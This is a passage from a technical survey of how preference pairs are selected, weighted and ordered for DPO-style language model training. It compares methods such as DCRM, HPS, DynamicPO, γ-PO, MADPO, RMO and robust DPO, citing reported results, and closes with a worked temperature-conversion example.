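The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a small reward model scores answers as a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and both weights start at zero. In every training pair, the chosen response is 1 unit more accurate and 3 units longer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the difference in that feature, so after one step the weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The model now ranks every training pair correctly. But if one answer is 1 unit more accurate and 3 units shorter than another, the model scores the more accurate answer lower, because 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8.

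A test with pairs like the training data would miss this fault. To detect it, a tester has to vary style and content separately, for example by comparing a plain correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one. Varying them separately in the training pairs also fixes the fault. If the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, the updates to the length weight cancel and only the accuracy weight grows. The problem is therefore a superficial difference that almost always accompanies the wide quality gap, not the gap itself.

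Labels from a judge can introduce such a difference too. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their pairs with GPT-4o, the trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer than with the size-based labels, and it did worse on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. They attribute this to language-model judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

A stronger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than Qwen 2.5 1.5B to trick into answering requests it should refuse. After Tülu was trained on pairs that favored 3B answers over 1.5B ones, its average resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. With pairs that favored 1.5B answers over 0.5B ones, it was 89.2. Geng and colleagues suggest that resistance fell because the chosen model was less resistant than the rejected one. That can only be part of the explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with Llama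 pairs in which the chosen model was more resistant.

### Dividing the gap by the distance

If irrelevant differences are the problem, a designer might look for pairs with a large quality gap but few differences overall. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this into a score, the *distance-calibrated reward margin*:

( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here r is the difference between the two responses' reward scores, and e is their *edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model is p. For small r, the numerator is close to r/4, so the score is roughly r/4 divided by e + p. A pair with a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 300 and a p of 99 scores 0.000025. A pair with a smaller gap of 0.03 scores higher, about 0.000037, if its edit distance is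 150 and its p is 49.

Huang and Goyal built several datasets from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and labelled most of them with the reward model ArmoRM. For pairs from a single source, they took the best and worst of five answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Preference pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.57 | 14.15 |
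| Both answers from the model itself | 22.36 | 22.80 |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| Both from Mistral 7B | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| One from each of Gemma and Mistral, labelled by ArmoRM | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma's answer always chosen | 13.26 | 10.31 |

The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in their labels. ArmoRM scored Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma reverses about 30% of the labels. It also means that every stylistic trait of Gemma's perfectly predicts the label. Gemma uses emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up stylistic differences of this kind. Wrong labels and style probably both contributed to the poor results, but this comparison can't separate their effects. Geng and colleagues had much better results from labels based on the source alone. Their paired models belonged to the same family,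 which may have left fewer stylistic differences for the trained model to learn.

To see what the models learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the models' answers before and after training. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned a relevant quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and was an improvement. For Llama 3.2, 37.5% of the differences were desired after training on its own answers, 34.2% after training on the mixed pairs with ArmoRM's labels, and 23.3% after training with Gemma's answer always chosen.

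Across all their datasets, the average combined score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, so accounting for distance helped. But the difference in log-probability alone had a correlation of −0.55, almost as strong as that of the combined score. Pairs that are close together also tend to come from a single source, often the model itself, which could be the real reason they work well.

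The better test keeps the pool of answers fixed and changes only the pairing. From five answers per prompt, Huang and Goyal selected the pair with the highest score instead of the pair with the widest reward gap. For Llama 3.2's own answers, the average gap shrank from 0.042 to 0.036, while the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. With Mistral's answers, the gap shrank from 0.021 to 0.018 and the win rate rose from 19.4% to 21.7%. The widest-gap rule always chooses the answer with the highest reward, so these gains can't have come from a higher average reward among the chosen answers. Each gain is small enough to be chance, however, and for Llama 2's own answers the win rate barely changed.

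### Pairs made by revision

Close pairs can be written as well as searched for. Huang and Goyal cite two earlier methods, by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) and by Guo and colleagues (2024), in which a stronger language model revises the rejected response to produce the chosen one. If the rejected response explains that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, the revision might correct the cause and keep the length, tone and layout. The pair then has a wide quality gap, and the model has little to learn from it besides the correction. Huang and Goyal point out that this requires access to a stronger model.

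Closeness helps little unless one answer is really better than the other. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from their score and selected pairs of Llama 2's answers only for small distance, the win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full score and 12.6% before training. Very close pairs also risk displacement, but the pairs Huang and Goyal selected were not nearly that close. In the pairs selected from Llama 3.2, the two answers still differed by an average of 356 token edits.

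## Methods that select, weight or order pairs by difficulty

Most of contrastive learning's remedies for badly chosen negatives have a counterpart in preference training. Few of these counterparts came from contrastive learning, and they measure difficulty in different ways, so rules with similar names can favour opposite pairs.

### Weighting hard rejected responses

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, do draw the link. They cite both FaceNet and the hard-sampling work of Robinson and colleagues for the idea that hard examples teach the most. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts with several scored answers to each prompt. It keeps the best as the chosen response and draws one rejected response from the others. If R_i is the reward model's score for answer i, the probability of drawing it is

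q_i = exp(γR_i) / (sum of exp(γR_j) over all the rejected answers)

where a larger γ favours high-scoring answers more strongly. Robinson and colleagues' weights have the same exponential form, with similarity to the anchor in place of the reward.

This substitution changes what "hard" means. The model being trained computes similarity, whereas the reward is an outside score, so HPS favours pairs with a small quality gap regardless of the model's margin. Zou and colleagues describe hard responses as closely resembling the best one, but two answers with similar scores may have few words in common. HPS also lacks the correction for false negatives that Robinson and colleagues combined with their weights. If the reward model ranks the top two answers in the wrong order, HPS will often train on that error.

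Zou and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 100 answers per prompt. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, they report that the reward margin (the model margin before multiplication by β) rose by 89% on average, though percentages are a poor summary here because many of the margins are negative or close to zero. With DPO, the margin rose from 0.35 to 2.72, but the reward score of the model's own answers hardly changed (0.431 before, 0.430 after), and neither did BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer (0.230 before, 0.232 after). With four other preference losses, the increases in margin were only between 0.01 and 0.88.

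A larger margin does not necessarily mean better answers. The margin can grow while both responses become less likely, and it is measured on two given responses rather than on those the model would write. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of candidate answers from 5 to 100, the margin under HPS grew from 0.60 to 2.72, while the reward of the model's answers stayed between 0.430 and 0.432.

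Their better evidence comes from a Qwen 2.5 model acting as judge, which rated the HPS model's answers above the DPO model's on 59% of the dialogue prompts and below them on 14%, with ties on the rest. The baseline may explain part of this lead, because ordinary DPO paired the best of the 100 answers with the worst, and Xiao and colleagues found that the very lowest answers make poor rejected responses. A baseline with moderately bad rejected responses would show whether near-best ones work any better.

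### Many rejected responses at once

Like search models, language models that recommend songs or books can train on many negatives at once, because there are always many items that a user did not pick. One loss for this purpose, DMPO, averages the implicit rewards r₁ to r_k of the rejected items:

−log σ( r_c − (r₁ + … + r_k) / k )

Every rejected item has the same weight, however well the model already separates it from the chosen one. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained this way on LastFM, a music dataset, where it had to pick the right item from 21 candidates. Its accuracy rose from 62.2% with one rejected item in training to 63.3% with three, then fell to 58.5% with 15, although the training loss kept falling. The model already gave more than 90% of the rejected items a lower probability than the chosen one,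 but the share it had not separated grew from 6.3% to 7.6% during training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the easy items dominated the gradient.

Wang and Liu's image encoders had the same problem when all negatives carried equal weight, and their two remedies also work here. One is softmax weighting. The accuracy of S-DPO, a softmax version of the loss, rose from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with 19. The other is to leave out the easy negatives, as Hu and colleagues' *DynamicPO* does. It keeps only the rejected items to which the model assigns a higher probability than to the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the most probable cluster. It also lowers β for the hardest items. With 19 rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%, but S-DPO's only from 67.5% to 68.4%, presumably because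 the softmax had already reduced the weight of the easy items. Hu and colleagues do not mention the parallel with contrastive learning.

LastFM contains only 1,220 listening histories, a tenth of which are used for testing, so five percentage points amount to about six histories. The gains over DMPO also appeared on larger collections of books (from 53.5% to 67.3%) and video games (from 63.8% to 69.9%). As in search, nobody has checked these negatives. The user might have enjoyed an item that the model ranks above the chosen one, and DynamicPO does not filter out such items.

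### Target margins that vary from pair to pair

FaceNet's loss demands the same margin α from every triplet. A preference loss can do this by subtracting a target t from the model margin m:

−log σ(m − t)

With a target margin t, the weight of a pair with margin m becomes σ(t − m), which stays above one half until m reaches t. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, uses one fixed target. Several later methods vary the target across pairs, but they differ in which pairs get larger targets.

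Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set the target to α·f(score difference), where f is any increasing function and α sets its strength. Pairs with a wider quality gap thus get a larger target, so training reflects the strength of preference, which standard DPO leaves out. They relate the method to the *softmax margin*, an older technique that penalizes worse mistakes more heavily, not to contrastive learning. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and plotted each model's reward against its distance from the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all the best trade-offs came from models trained with an offset, and with 7,500 pairs about two thirds did.

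Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead make the target depend on the model margin in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Their method, γ-PO, starts from max(0, t − m), which has the form of FaceNet's loss, and replaces it with the smooth version above. It raises the target for pairs with high margins and lowers it for pairs with low margins, keeping the average constant and using a penalty to limit the changes. Sun and colleagues reason that a high margin suggests a reliable label, and they connect this approach to *label smoothing*, the practice of treating labels as slightly uncertain.

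γ-PO raised the average of three chat win rates by 2.1 to 5.8 points across four models compared with SimPO, which uses a fixed target. Its robustness to noise was less clear. When Sun and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for Mistral-7B, the average fell by 4.3 points with γ-PO (from 29.0 to 24.7) and by 3.8 points with SimPO (from 26.9 to 23.1), though γ-PO still scored higher.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, strengthens the close pairs. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model. If h is that model's score difference in favour of the chosen response, MADPO multiplies the DPO loss by

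w = σ(c·h) / σ(h)

where c is above 1 when h is small, equals 1 at a threshold and falls below 1 beyond it. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with gap h. For close pairs, the loss is then lowest at a margin of c·h instead of h, so the model learns a stronger preference than the labels imply.

MADPO is meant to do the reverse for wide gaps, but Rho weakens this effect by setting w to 1 whenever the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, to keep training stable. When both possible labels are taken into account, the best margin is then h + log w, which is at most 0.7 below h because w is always above one half for these pairs. This fits Rho's ablation, in which most of the gain came from amplifying the close pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, MADPO's net win rate was about 5% higher than the strongest rival's, β-DPO, at ordinary sampling temperatures.

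*β-DPO* (2024) adjusts the penalty strength for a whole batch. As Rho describes it, the rule is

β_batch = β · [ 1 + k · (average margin in the batch − M₀) ]

with k between 0 and 1 and M₀ a chosen threshold. Batches with small margins get a low β, which lets the model move further. The formula can go wrong, however. With k at 0.5 and an average margin 3 below the threshold, β_batch is negative and training pushes the wrong way. A second part of the method resamples each batch in favour of pairs with margins near M₀, which makes it the closest relative of FaceNet's semi-hard band. In Sun and colleagues' tests, β-DPO beat DPO by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

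γ-PO and MADPO seem to contradict each other, yet both report gains. One reason is that γ-PO looks at the model margin and MADPO at an estimate of the quality gap, and a pair can have a high margin and a small gap. The two rules also agree about some doubtful labels. γ-PO gives a low target to pairs that the model ranks against their label, and w is below 1 when the reward model mildly disagrees with the label. In addition, both make fairly small changes to a loss that already favours unlearned pairs. For pairs that the reward model ranks as labelled, w always lies between 0.5 and 2. Finally, Sun and colleagues used the best and worst of five answers according to a reward model, while Rho used human labels. Only a comparison on the same pairs could show which rule is better.

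### Filtering and batch design

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) combines two filters, a rule for building batches and an extra loss term. It measures a pair's margin as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference model. The first filter removes a pair if the starting model gives the rejected response a higher probability and training a copy on the full dataset widens the gap, because the pair's label then probably conflicts with the rest of the data. The second filter randomly removes some of the pairs whose margins remain close to zero after training. (The paper's formula would keep those pairs and remove the ones with large margins, but its reported settings match the description in its text.) The filters use another model to find doubtful labels, as Qu and colleagues did with a cross-encoder in search. Removing about 6% of the pairs raised length-controlled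 win rates by 2.1 to 3.7 points.

The batch rule sorts the pairs by margin, distributes them so that every batch covers the whole range, and then swaps pairs between batches to increase the variance within each batch. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) against the model before preference training.

| Model | Low-variance batches | Random batches | High-variance batches |
|---|---|---|---|
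| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 56.7 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 59.7 |

Ru and colleagues attribute the improvements to variance, but the sizes of the improvements don't match the changes in variance. Going from low-variance to random batches multiplied the variance by 30 to 40, while going from random to high-variance batches added only 7% to 8%. Yet the second step helped more for three of the four models. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.75 points, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

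The parallel with contrastive learning is also weak here. When a search model is trained, the batch determines which negatives each query is compared with. Each pair in DPO has its own loss, and the pairs in a batch affect one another only through the averaged gradient.

The extra loss term pushes margins above the median. With all three parts, win rates were 5.3 to 5.8 points higher than with ordinary DPO. When Ru and colleagues strengthened the extra loss term further, the margins and the accuracy of the model's rankings kept rising, but the win rate fell. This is another sign that increasing the margin does not reliably improve the answers.

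### Correcting for wrong labels

Chuang and colleagues' debiased loss estimates how much the false negatives contribute and subtracts it. The same algebra works for preference labels. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss with the correct label, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss with the label reversed, and suppose that a share ε of labels flip at random. *Robust DPO* uses

[ (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

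Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the unwanted terms cancel and leave ℓ(m), the loss on clean data. *Conservative DPO* adds the second term instead:

(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m)

This is label smoothing. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so training reduces the margin on easy pairs that exceed it. Robust DPO keeps increasing the margin on easy pairs, with a weight of ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125, even when the margin is already very large.

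*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports that the robust loss did significantly better than both DPO and the conservative version, which the paper calls a heuristic. Sun and colleagues tested a loss they call "robust DPO", but the formula they print is the conservative one. This loss raised the average score from 39.5 to 44.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B but had little effect for Gemma 2 9B (64.6 and 64.4).

Both corrections assume one flip rate for the whole dataset. The DPO loss already allows for the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so that disagreement needs no correction. Additional errors, such as those of a biased judge, may be much more common among close pairs. A single ε would then correct those pairs too little, just as a single ρ removes too few false negatives when a designer concentrates on hard negatives.

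### From easy to hard

Contrastive training often moves from easier to harder negatives, as in ANCE. Curry-DPO (also spelled Curri-DPO) applies this order to preference pairs. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge ranks four answers to each prompt, and the best is always the chosen response. The model trains first with the worst answer as the rejected response, then the third-best, then the second-best. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference, which resets every margin to zero.

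Later papers sort the pairs differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* ranks all the pairs in a dataset on one scale that depends on the model, instead of ranking only within each prompt. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) arranges pairs on a grid by two measures of difficulty and chooses the path through it based on the model's progress. It reports significant improvements for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For image generators, *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) begins with pairs of images that are far apart in a reward model's ranking.

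It is less clear that the order itself helps, since Gao and colleagues' gains came mostly from leaving out the hard pairs. Curry-DPO saves its closest pairs for the last stage, whereas Pang and colleagues switch to imitation at that point. Replacing the reference model also complicates the comparison, because it lets the model move further from its starting point whatever the order. A fair test would keep the stages and the new references but shuffle the pairs among the stages.

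### Four answers under each rule

Suppose a prompt asks for 180°C in Fahrenheit. Answer A gives 356°F and explains the conversion, B gives only the number, C explains the conversion fluently but gets 256°F, and D repeats one word. A reward model scores them 5, 4.5, 3 and 0. Partway through training, the model ranks A slightly above B and far above D, but it still ranks C above A. The table shows how each rule treats the three pairs in which A is the chosen response. Plain numbers show how strongly the rule pushes on the model margin, and percentages show the chance that it selects the pair. DynamicPO and RMO use plain log-probabilities, which are assumed to rank the answers in the same way.

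| Rule | A over B | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality gap* | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| *Model margin* | 0.2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| HPS with γ = 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| DynamicPO | drop | keep | drop |
| Offset equal to the quality gap | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Fixed target of 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| γ-PO with targets of 0.85, 0.76 and 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| MADPO with c = 1.54, 1 and 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
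| β-DPO's filter, centred on a margin of 1 | 61% | 27% | 11% |
| RMO's filters | may drop | may drop | keep |
| Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Curry-DPO | third stage | second stage | first stage |

Ordinary DPO already pushes hardest on the pair with the fluent mistake, and the rules that only adjust the loss don't change that. Even γ-PO, which favours high margins, raises the push on the pair with D only from 0.12 to 0.17. Rules that select pairs make a much larger difference. HPS would train almost entirely on A over B, a pair that RMO's second filter might discard.

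The pair with C also has a negative margin, which a wrong label typically produces, but here the reward scores agree with the label. If the reward model had scored C two points above A, the offset would be −2 and the push would drop from 0.92 to 0.18. DPO's push would still be 0.62, and so would MADPO's if its threshold were 2, because the cutoff would set w to 1.
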